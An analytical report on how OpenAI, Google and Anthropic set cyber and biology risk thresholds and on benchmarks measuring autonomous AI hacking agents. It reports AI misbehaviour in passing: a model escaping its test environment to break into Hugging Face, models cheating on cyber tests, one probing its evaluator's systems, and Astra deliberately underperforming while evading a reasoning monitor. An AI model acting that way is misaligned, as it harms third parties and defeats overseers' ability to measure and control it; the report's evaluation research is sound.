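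On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this judgment on internal tests from the previous few days and on expert assessments. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent. According to its governance framework, OpenAI had previously treated models as over a threshold when it could not show that they were under it.

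OpenAI gave more detail on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Some training and testing of Astra had continued under the new controls, but a significant number of jobs were still on hold. OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It was delaying its largest planned training run until it had more evidence that the models behaved as intended.

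The Critical threshold was only part of the reason for these pauses. In July, an OpenAI model other than Astra had malfunctioned during a cyber evaluation, escaping its isolated environment and breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) links the two-week pause to that incident. The pause is therefore weak evidence of what the threshold alone would have led OpenAI to do.

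On 1 September, 25 days after its first announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. It had restarted the large training run four days earlier. It released the model on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra and kept the Critical rating (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). The company said new safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, and it limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities.

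How well this followed the framework depends on how strictly one reads OpenAI's 2025 commitment to "halt further development" of a model at Critical until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A strict reader could argue that all development of Astra should have stopped on 7 August and not resumed until OpenAI published that standard. A more lenient reader could say that OpenAI specified the controls as it went along and was then free to continue any work that complied with them. The framework leaves the decision to OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee.

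The critique of the 2025 revision anticipated this difficulty, objecting that the sections on safeguards say almost nothing about how sure OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI disagreed at the time, and its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. The threshold did have effects, since the company delayed Astra and changed how it trained the model. But outsiders can't easily check whether the safeguards were sufficient, because the framework gives no figure for what counts as sufficient.

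### The evidence for the Critical rating

The evidence OpenAI published fits the first condition much better than the second. In expert-led assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working exploits. It also did very well on tests of exploit development. OpenAI did not say which condition Astra had met, and it did not describe Astra planning and completing a whole attack when given only a goal. Meeting either condition is enough for the rating, so the rating does not show that Astra could carry out a full intrusion by itself.

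It is also unclear whether two systems count as "many", and the published account omits how much the experts helped during the assessments. OpenAI had good reason to accept incomplete evidence because it was deciding whether to add safeguards. Judging how autonomous the model is requires stronger evidence.

OpenAI's plain-language summary also softens the condition slightly, perhaps only to simplify the wording. It describes a model that can find and exploit flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". An attacker who steps in twice overnight has intervened without guiding each step, so a human-steered workflow could fit the summary but fail the formal condition, which OpenAI quotes unchanged on the same page.

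The rating describes the model with its restrictions loosened. OpenAI notes that its test results reflect the access it gives approved defenders, while ordinary users get a more restricted version. A criminal with an ordinary account could therefore do less with the model than the rating suggests, though one who stole the model might be able to do more.

OpenAI requires safeguards for Critical models even before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, gives Astra's cyber abilities and its "ability to act autonomously" as the two reasons for protecting internal use.

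### The rewrite still to come

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds, and that most of the document dated from 2023. At the end of September, the company was still working on a framework for its new training practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

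The old levels remained in use in the meantime. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has sections on tests for Critical cyber abilities. Both GPT-6.2 models received a Critical rating for cybersecurity and a High rating for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

A day later OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which organises safeguards by stage: research, use by staff, and release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists OpenAI's reasons for being especially strict during research. Models at that stage have not finished their safety training, researchers sometimes run very large groups of agents (in one case 10,000 on a single mathematical problem), and training involves huge numbers of actions that no person reviews individually.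 Unlike the capability thresholds, which concern what a model could do if allowed, the last two reasons concern how much a system does unattended in practice.

OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework repeats most of the High and Critical wording under the names Tier 2 and Tier 3. When it came out, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. One difference is that in Tier 2, OpenAI now names who it is worried about, referring to "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". The Tier 3 examples are more explicit about autonomy than the thresholds are, and include campaigns that the model directs and sustained operations without human intervention.

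### Google's two cyber levels become one

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, at first set separate thresholds for models acting autonomously and models helping a person. Version 1.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, has two cyber thresholds. (Google calls all its main thresholds "Critical Capability Levels", a term unrelated to OpenAI's Critical rating.) A model reaches "cyber autonomy level 1" if it can fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with limited security. It reaches "cyber enablement level 1" if it can enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as disrupting critical national infrastructure.

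Google gave a different reason for each threshold. People with little expertise can already attack poorly defended organisations, so Google expected automation to matter there because it would cut costs and allow attacks at scale. Severe attacks on important targets require a lot of expertise and effort, and Google worried that a model could help amateurs get past the difficult steps. The first reason matches the labour argument for autonomy.

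Version 1.0 also set a general autonomy threshold for models that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of themselves on rented hardware. Google presented this ability as a misuse risk because a well-equipped attacker could use such a model to expand an operation in ways that would be hard to contain.

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) has one cyber threshold in place of the earlier two. A model reaches this threshold, "cyber uplift level 1", if it gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The framework also no longer has a general autonomy threshold. Google has added an early-warning level for models that might evade oversight, but places it under misalignment.

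Google gives a reason for how securely it thinks developers should store a model that meets the new cyber definition, but that reason does not explain why one level replaced two. Google may have decided that the harm matters more than whether a person supervises the agent, especially since an attacker can run the same agent either way. It may also have wanted to focus on the most severe outcomes, though both explanations are inferences.

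The change has a drawback if "high-impact" excludes attacks on small, poorly defended organisations. The old autonomy threshold covered these attacks, and a large automated campaign of them could do great damage in total even if no single attack was severe. Version 3.1 also introduces a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe. Google applies this tier to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but not to cyberattacks, though it may add other risks later.

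Google still uses automation as a threshold for AI research. A model reaches the top level if it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost. The cost condition makes this threshold more precise than OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber. It excludes automation that costs far more than the people it replaces, which is sensible if the concern is that the equivalent of many more researchers will suddenly become available.

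Google and OpenAI also differ on when safeguards must be in place. For misuse, Google requires deployment safeguards only before it releases a model to outsiders, although it also protects the model from theft. This timing reflects a focus on uplift, since a model can't help criminals who have no access to it. OpenAI's Critical threshold applies during development, because a model that can hack by itself might cause harm inside the company's own network.

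| Cyber threshold | What the model must be able to do | May a person help along the way? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2023, Medium | Save operators a lot of time | Yes |
| OpenAI 2023, High | Exploit hardened targets, or carry out a strategy it is given | No |
| OpenAI 2025, High | Remove bottlenecks to larger operations | Unclear |
| OpenAI 2023 and 2025, Critical | Produce zero-day exploits for many hardened systems, or attack from a goal alone | No |
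| Google 2024, autonomy | Automate opportunistic attacks on weakly defended organisations | No |
| Google 2024, enablement | Enable an amateur to carry out severe attacks | Yes |
| Google 2026, uplift | Add severe expected harm through high-impact attacks | Yes, but help is not required |

### Anthropic's approach in 2025

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, set formal thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for AI research, but not for cyberattacks. It listed cyber operations among the abilities that needed more investigation and might later require stronger safeguards. Its description covered models that could greatly "enhance or automate" sophisticated, destructive attacks, so it included both models that help human attackers and models that act autonomously. This version does not establish how Anthropic classifies its current models.

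A company can address a risk without setting a threshold for it. Anthropic could still test models for hacking ability and restrict access to them. But outsiders had no stated level at which they could expect it to act, whereas they had one when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level.

### Biological thresholds

For biological weapons, all three companies have mainly asked how much a model helps a person. OpenAI's framework rates a model High if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known biological or chemical threats than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice. In 2024 Google had separate levels for helping amateurs with known threats and helping experts with new ones. It now has a single main level, for helping attackers with low to medium resources.

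Google explained in 2024 that most non-experts lack the necessary knowledge, so a model that supplied it could make society much more vulnerable to malicious amateurs. The need for laboratory work is another reason to focus on people.

But OpenAI does include autonomy at the Critical level for biology. A model reaches that level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to equipment, it can complete the whole engineering or production process "without human intervention". The second criterion depends on automated laboratories as well as the model, so developers could find it hard to test with a model alone.

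These differences make ratings hard to compare across subjects. The GPT-6.2 models are rated Critical for cyber because they have met a condition for autonomous work, but only High for biology, where they have not met a different set of conditions. The higher cyber rating doesn't mean that OpenAI considers them more dangerous as hacking tools than as biological ones.

### What each kind of threshold misses

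A threshold based on autonomy can miss an AI system that helps an attacker who stays involved. The agent in the earlier example, which let one person manage up to 26 attacks at once, would not meet any threshold that requires the AI to work without human intervention. OpenAI's High threshold might cover such an agent because the agent removes a bottleneck. Google's 2024 autonomy threshold would not have covered it, and the enablement threshold would have covered it only if the agent also enabled amateurs to carry out severe attacks.

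OpenAI's Critical threshold also requires hardened targets and either zero-day exploits or a new strategy. An agent that only exploited known, unfixed flaws would not be Critical, however well and independently it worked, even though Google's chief threat analyst says such flaws are still the usual targets.

Uplift thresholds have a different weakness, because some ways of measuring uplift miss an increase in the number of attempted attacks. Suppose a gang makes 100 attempts a year and succeeds in 10, and each success does $1 million of damage. A model that doubles the gang's success rate raises the annual damage from $10 million to $20 million. A model that leaves the success rate at 10% but lets the gang make 300 attempts raises it to $30 million. An experiment that compares people's performance on a single task, with and without AI, would detect only the first improvement. A test of full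 autonomy would detect the second only if the gang no longer had to supervise its agents.

Google's current definition avoids this problem in principle, because expected harm includes both the number of attacks and their success. But evaluators can't observe expected harm in a test, so they have to estimate how many people would attack, how often, and how well defenders would respond. Two careful teams could reach very different answers about the same model. It is easier to check whether an agent finished a task without help.

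Measured uplift also depends on the baseline. OpenAI measures its biological High threshold against the tools of 2021, and Google measures against a world without generative AI. These baselines don't move as AI improves, so a company can't argue that a dangerous model adds nothing because last year's model was nearly as good. Google does consider other companies' models later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If similarly capable models with weaker safeguards are already public, its own release would add less risk. That may be true of each release, but the total risk can keep growing if every developer reasons this way.

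The size of the harm matters under either approach. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harms in its governance framework include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from "a single incident". If each break-in caused $1 million in losses, an automated campaign would need more than 1,000 victims to pass the $1 billion limit, and investigators would have to count the whole campaign as one incident. The opportunistic attacks that gain most from autonomy are therefore among the least likely to count as severe.

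OpenAI's discarded Medium level came closest to measuring how much human work an attack still requires. It was based on how much time the model saved an operator, so it could reflect a change from a full day's work to a few minutes. But OpenAI defined it for separate tasks, without including whether the whole attack succeeded.

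## Tests of AI agents working alone

To test whether a model can hack "without human intervention", testers have it work alone on short security puzzles and attacks on simulated servers and networks, and estimate the length of task it can finish. Many of the older tests are now too easy for the best models. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest simulated network it had tested them on. How much such a result shows about real attacks depends on what the testers supplied and what they left out.

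### Security puzzles

Capture-the-flag puzzles come from hacking competitions. The tester hides a piece of text, the flag, in a system with a weakness, and the agent passes if it retrieves the flag. A computer can mark the answer, so testers can run hundreds of puzzles with little effort and compare models.

Models have improved at these puzzles quickly. OpenAI's models scored 27% in August 2025 and 76% that November, according to the company's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). In April 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the institute's expert-level puzzles. No model had solved any of those before April 2025.

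By September, GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious browser flaws that had been disclosed more recently. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

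A harder test, ExploitGym, has 869 challenges. Each one gives the agent the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and the agent has to build an exploit that takes control of a remote copy. Astra solved 42.4%, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. As a measure of autonomy, this figure is too generous because the agent is told the flaw, and finding it can be a large part of the work. The figure is also too strict because an agent that breaks in through a different flaw gets no credit, even though that exploit would be just as useful to a criminal.

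The Decoder reported that every frontier model the institute checked tried to cheat on its cyber tests, and that GPT-5.6 Sol was the most inclined to search the internet for solutions. An agent that looks up the answer gets credit for hacking it didn't do. For ExploitGym, OpenAI kept the agents offline and had a second AI system confirm that each exploit used the intended flaw.

Even an accurate puzzle score leaves out most of what makes an intrusion hard to automate. The puzzle reveals that a weakness exists and roughly where it is, and the agent never has to choose which of several machines to try next. Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, CAIBench, in which models scored about 70% on security knowledge but only 20% to 40% in multi-step scenarios.

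### Three hundred servers

In *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 300 servers they had built, each running one program with a publicly known flaw. Half the servers also ran one secure program and the other half ran three, so the agent had to work out for itself which program to attack. It received the server's address, a goal and a standard set of security tools, and had to take control of the server within 40 minutes or 40 steps.

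The test covered 19 models released between June 2024 and December 2025. The best was Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which took control of 69.3% of the easier servers and 68.7% of the harder ones, a difference of one server out of 150. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was close behind. None of the other 17 exceeded 54%, and the weakest scored 12.0% and 10.7%.

These percentages count a server as taken if the agent succeeded in at least one of three tries. The success rate for a single try was probably lower, but the published figure doesn't show by how much. Gemini's rate per try could be anywhere from 23%, if it succeeded only once in three tries on each server it took, to 69%, if it succeeded every time on those servers. The rate per try matters most to an attacker who expects the first failure to raise an alarm.

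The agents' tools also included ready-made exploits. Gemini used one against a flaw that became public three months after its training data ended. It had to identify the program and pick the right exploit, but someone else had already done the most specialised work. This setup is realistic because criminals can get the same tools, but it means the study measured a model and a toolkit together.

Luo and colleagues attribute most of the stronger models' failures to limited tools and clumsy use of them rather than to weak reasoning. Hacking results also correlated strongly with scores on a benchmark of general ability (0.89 and 0.83), so developers may produce better hacking agents without intending to. The newest models in the study were a year old by December 2026, so the 69.3% success rate is a poor guide to what current models can do. It also covers only getting into one machine, which is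 an early stage of most intrusions.

### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network built for testing attack and defence. The AI Security Institute describes tests in which an agent gets a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and works towards it over many steps. Unlike a puzzle, a range requires the agent to remember what it has found, use it later and recover from dead ends.

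The AI Security Institute's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections, according to The Decoder. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, doing so in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. A newer version finished in six of ten attempts, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

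Ten attempts are too few to be sure that the second version was better on this range. If it was, the improvement in each step may have been small. If the 32 steps are independent, as assumed in the earlier calculation about supervision, a 30% chance of finishing requires 96.3% reliability at each step (0.963³² ≈ 0.30), and a 60% chance requires 98.4%. An agent that makes half as many mistakes can therefore finish about twice as often.

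The newest range, Zero Energy, is harder because its designers tried to make it secure. "The Last Ones" contains weaknesses that its builders planted for attackers to find. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the institute planted no route into Zero Energy and that the network went through a security design review. An agent that succeeds there has therefore found a weakness the designers missed.

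GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the quickest run as 5 hours 18 minutes, at an estimated computing cost of $50. It also reports that a setup error gave the model a head start. The 12 successes are therefore weaker evidence of the model's ability, although the error can't explain the gap between the models if Sol had the same advantage.

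After twelve successes in a row, the agent's true success rate on this network is probably above 78%, though it could still be below 100%. An agent with a 78% rate would manage such a run about once in 20 (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). In the earlier calculation, supervision was hardly worthwhile once an agent could finish alone 82% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra appears to have reached that point on a network like Zero Energy, but Mythos Preview had not reached it on an easier network in April.

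### The length of task a model can finish

Time horizons, the measure behind the forecast of highly autonomous agents, put puzzles of different lengths on one scale. The institute's later figures use a success rate of 80%. For example, it estimated that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

The horizon had been growing faster than the forecast assumed. By February 2026 the institute had cut its estimate of the doubling time from eight months to 4.7. With the faster rate and no other change, the forecast date for a month-long hacking task moves from the second quarter of 2030 to about the middle of 2028. This correction is rough because the faster rate is for 80% reliability and the forecast uses 50%. Two later models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than the faster trend predicted.

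The test's tasks are too short to show where either of those two models would start to fail. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and did the same on the sixth once the institute removed its limit on computing.

A long horizon also doesn't mean an agent can run an intrusion of the same length, since the tasks are self-contained exercises such as taking a program apart to see how it works. The institute timed experts on just over a third of the tasks, and the other lengths are estimates. The measure is good for comparing models over time, so the institute keeps the computing limit fixed even though the limit makes every model look weaker.

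### OpenAI's tests under expert supervision

Two days after announcing that Astra was Critical, OpenAI published a system card explaining how much its experts had helped during their assessments, which the announcement had not covered. The experts could stop the model for safety reasons and check its results, but they could not give it ideas or specialist knowledge, or influence what it investigated. OpenAI contrasts this with ordinary research using agents, where a person points the agent at a familiar part of the program and keeps it out of dead ends.

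Astra worked on widely used software, including a browser and the core of an operating system. It had the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. It broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the released version. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the released version, which took another 12 hours. Breaking into the operating system took 12 hours in all.

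On a strict reading, the second request for the browser could count as a human correction, because someone checked the agent's work, saw that it had beaten an easier target than intended, and sent it back. But the testers had supplied the software, so they were probably correcting their own mistake, and they gave no hint about how to proceed. A larger gap in the evidence is that OpenAI gives no success rate. It mentions several such evaluations and describes two successes.

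Even this account is more informative than most. Luo and colleagues complain that the system cards of OpenAI and Anthropic leave out details of scaffolds, targets and scoring, so other researchers can't repeat the tests. They also say OpenAI's evaluations have often given models extensive information about the target, such as which versions of programs it runs. Their criticism came three months before the Astra card, but it still applies to results reported only as a benchmark's name and a percentage.

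### What counts as unaided

All the tests in this table had no human help during the run, but they gave the agents very different starting points.

| Test | What the agent starts with | How success counts | Time or computing | Defenders responding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues' servers | An address and standard tools | At least once in three tries | 40 minutes or 40 steps | No |
| The Last Ones | Access to the network | Share of all runs | 100 million tokens | No |
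| Zero Energy | A head start from a setup error | Share of completed runs | Quickest run about $50 | No |
| ExploitGym | Source code and a described flaw | Only through the intended flaw | Limit on tokens, none on time | Not part of the test |
| OpenAI's expert-led tests | A goal, source code and tools | Successes described, no rate | Up to 41 hours | Not part of the test |

Hints make an agent look more autonomous because they replace decisions it would otherwise have to make. Some older benchmarks named the vulnerable program, or even told the agent what kind of file to send it. The 300-server study removed such hints, but every server in it contained a serious flaw. A real attacker would waste time on servers without one, although an opportunistic attacker can move on to another server.

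The access an agent starts with determines which part of an intrusion a test covers. "The Last Ones" begins after the attacker has entered the network, and the 300-server study ends at about that point. An agent could pass both tests without showing that it can connect the two stages. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) reports that existing tests rarely cover this connection well, from a flaw in a public website to control of the network behind it.

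The number of attempts can change a result greatly. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for developers, reports results for ten long attack scenarios. Across the same runs, Astra solved nine of the scenarios at least once but had an average success rate of 59%. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 27%. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) argues that earlier research measured only whether a model could succeed, not whether it did so reliably. That study ran each model 100 times against one target, with the same instructions and scaffold, to measure the variation.

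The computing budget matters just as much. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the institute's research paper on its first two ranges, compared seven models at different budgets. Each tenfold increase in budget brought roughly the same gain in performance, and the researchers saw no plateau. The institute allows 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) for each task in its time-horizon tests and up to 100 million on its ranges, so the same model could seem to need help in one setting but not in the other.

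The scaffold is a less visible kind of help. CAIBench found that the pairing of model and scaffold could change results by a factor of up to 2.6. A scaffold written for hacking contains its developer's expertise, such as the order in which to try things. An agent using one still runs without intervention, but it received some human guidance in advance. The institute measures its time horizons with a simple scaffold, so they probably understate what a skilled attacker could get from the same model.

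The AI Security Institute turned off the models' cyber safeguards for Zero Energy, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results do not describe the public versions. The results are closer to what someone could do with a stolen model, or eventually with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. On the institute's narrower tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a leading closed model from four months earlier. The institute cautions that this four-month gap doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in capability.

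### Ranges and defended organisations

None of these tests had a security team trying to stop the agent. On the institute's earlier ranges, there was also no penalty for actions that would set off alarms, so the agent could try one thing after another until something worked. In a company with good monitoring, the same behaviour might get it removed from the network at an early step.

Defenders could greatly reduce how often an agent completes an attack, even if it makes no technical mistakes. Suppose defenders have a 5% chance of noticing and removing the agent at each step of a 32-step attack. It would finish only 19% of the time (0.95³²). If the chance were 1%, it would finish 72% of the time. On a range without defenders, it would score 100% in both cases. The 5% and 1% figures are invented, and real defenders don't notice each step independently.

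The available tests suggest that stealth has improved much less than other skills. Irregular tested evasion separately, and Astra succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the same set of exercises, Astra's success at finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% to 100%. Astra's advantage over its predecessor on Zero Energy may therefore be smaller on a monitored network, though nobody has published that comparison.

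Many organisations have nobody monitoring their networks overnight, so a test range without defenders is fairly realistic for them. The institute concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access. Zero Energy extends that finding to a network with stronger controls. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by saying organisations must reassess their resilience now.

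Models have also found weaknesses in a system built for ordinary work, rather than in a purpose-built range. In a two-week exercise, the AI Security Institute used various models to look for errors in a test copy of its own research platform, and it found and fixed several real problems. But the institute's staff ran the search, and finding a weakness falls far short of carrying out an undetected intrusion.

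### Failed tests

An agent can fail a test for reasons that wouldn't stop an attacker. In April, Mythos Preview could not complete "Cooling Tower", the institute's simulation of an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network, so the test didn't measure whether it could attack the industrial systems. The newer version of the model later completed the simulation in three of ten attempts.

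A failed run may also do a lot of damage. The April version of Mythos Preview failed to finish "The Last Ones" in seven of its ten attempts, but it averaged 22 of the 32 steps across all ten. An attacker who wanted a single file might have obtained it by then. But completing 22 easy steps would gain an attacker little if the valuable data could be reached only after the 23rd.

Models sometimes fail because the test is faulty. A configuration error made one of the institute's cyber tasks impossible, and one model responded by trying to get into the institute's own testing systems. Refusals can also look like inability. On a biology test in the Astra system card, the model answered 63% of questions correctly, or 90% if its refusals count as correct answers. A version that never refused would score somewhere between the two.

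Two tests of Astra gave seemingly conflicting results on hardened software. Irregular set it 226 challenges on real products, and it solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved none of the seven in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no success against a fully hardened target. Astra's browser exploit worked only because the testers had switched off the sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page away from the rest of the computer. Yet in OpenAI's own assessment, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox. The tests used different targets, and OpenAI's agents had source code, web access and up to 41 hours, while Irregular's worked without the public internet. Irregular's results alone could have suggested that Astra was unable to escape a hardened browser's sandbox.

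A model could also fail on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its score fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also instructed it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate errors. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI did not report that Astra had underperformed on its own initiative in these tests, but concluded that it probably could not reliably detect the model hiding its abilities.

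## Experiments that vary how much people help

To measure what a person adds to an agent's work, researchers have to compare agents attempting the same tasks with different amounts of help. A person can choose a direction, such as which machine to attack next. They can also correct errors, such as a misread result, or supply expertise that the model lacks, such as knowledge of an unusual program. Most studies mix these kinds of help. The difference matters for misuse because almost any attacker can tell an agent to try something else, but only a skilled one can tell it what it has got wrong.

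### Two comparisons from 2024

*AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o could break into 33 vulnerable systems. Twenty-two were training exercises, and 11 contained flaws from real software. The agent broke into 21% of the systems alone and 64% with a person's help. Its success rate rose most on the systems with real flaws, from one of the 11 to eight.

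The person split each job into sub-tasks, such as finding the target, getting in, and looking for a way to gain more control, and gave these to the agent one at a time, but did not operate the computer. After each sub-task, the agent wrote a report, which the person used to decide what to ask for next. In one example, the person told the agent that it had made a mistake and did not yet have full control of the machine. The person therefore provided direction, correction, and the expertise to know which stage should come next.

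On the real flaws, the agent identified the right weakness about half the time when working alone and every time with human help. Without help, it tended to rely on its first scan without looking more closely. Human help made less difference where the agent lacked a skill. On four cryptography tasks, successes rose only from zero to one with help.

The study can't show how much of the gain came from the person, because the assisted version also cleared the agent's working memory after each sub-task and kept only the report. Gioacchini and colleagues say this helped the agent stay focused, but software could do it without a person. The study didn't test an agent that had its memory cleared but got no human help.

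*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) used questions written in advance instead of a live helper. It tested eight models on 40 puzzles from professional hacking competitions, first unguided and then with each puzzle broken into a series of questions, such as which file contains the flaw. The last question always asked for the flag, so the two sets of results are comparable. The average success rate barely changed, from 9.7% to 10.9%. Four models improved and three got worse, mostly by one or two puzzles, and one stayed the same.

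Guidance helped models solve some harder puzzles. Unguided, no model solved a puzzle that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. With guidance and three attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one that had taken the fastest team 2 hours 3 minutes. But guided runs allowed five steps per question, while unguided runs allowed 15 steps for the whole puzzle, so some guided runs had more steps as well as more help. On the hardest puzzle, the questions indicated the right kind of attack, but no model could carry it out.

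Written questions can supply direction and expertise, but they don't change when the agent makes a mistake. This may be why guidance helped much less in Cybench than in AutoPenBench, though the tasks and scaffolds also differed.

### An operator who makes no decisions

A "human in the loop" doesn't always contribute judgement. In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) compared an old and a new version of PentestGPT, an assistant that other researchers classify in very different ways. In the old version, an operator typed the commands the model proposed and sent back the output. Under the study's rules, the operator could not choose actions, correct the model or change the plan.

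The old version ran Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. It solved the easiest of three practice machines every time, but got only about halfway through the other two. The new version ran Claude Opus 4.8 with no operator and solved all three machines in every trial. The model, scaffold and memory system all changed too, so this doesn't show that removing the operator helped. Solutions to all three machines are also public, so the models may have seen them in training.

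In each of the three failed runs that the researchers reviewed, the old version kept trying variations of a tactic that wasn't working, even though it had already found information pointing to another route. An operator allowed to say "try something else" might have rescued those runs. Newer models can get stuck similarly. Claude Opus 5 never got in during three exploratory runs on a longer target, because it kept surveying and testing the same two services until it had used up its 60 decisions. Lovelace and colleagues did not repeat those runs with a person choosing the direction.

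### ARTEMIS and the professionals

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues paid ten security professionals to look for flaws in a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. They gave the same job to several AI agents, including their own system, ARTEMIS, and scored up to ten hours of work from each participant. The better version of ARTEMIS reported 11 flaws, nine of them valid, and finished second overall, behind one of the professionals. A cheaper version beat half of the professionals.

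None of the professionals worked with ARTEMIS, so the ranking doesn't show what they would have added to it. The professionals and ARTEMIS had different strengths, which suggests that the professionals would have added something. Because ARTEMIS struggled with graphical screens, it missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found in a remote-control tool. But it broke into an old server that the professionals gave up on when its web page wouldn't open in their browsers.

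Lin and colleagues did vary the amount of help in a smaller follow-up. They took four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and gave the cheaper version of ARTEMIS hints at five levels of detail. It found all four flaws, but one of them only with the most detailed hint. With less detailed hints, it often reported some minor problem on the same machine and moved on. The researchers conclude that the agent had more trouble recognising flaws than exploiting them. That fits the AutoPenBench result, but it is based on one attempt at each level.

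The main study also lacked a realistic defence, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. It included only ten professionals, so the ranking could easily have been different with another group.

### Competitions

Competitions provide larger samples than experiments but less control over conditions. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) reports on two contests in which AI teams competed against people. In the first, the best AI team finished in the top 5% of 403 teams, and four of the seven agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges. In the second, the better of two agents solved 20 of the 62 challenges and came 859th. The contests don't show what a person adds to an agent, and an "AI team" may have had some human help. *CAI* (2025), a paper on the Alias Robotics agent, describes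 its entry in one such contest as "mostly autonomous", with minimal human supervision.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of a 24-hour university contest with 17 new challenges. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study and could use an AI assistant that ran Anthropic's models. The researchers also ran four agent scaffolds with the same models and no human help. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams.

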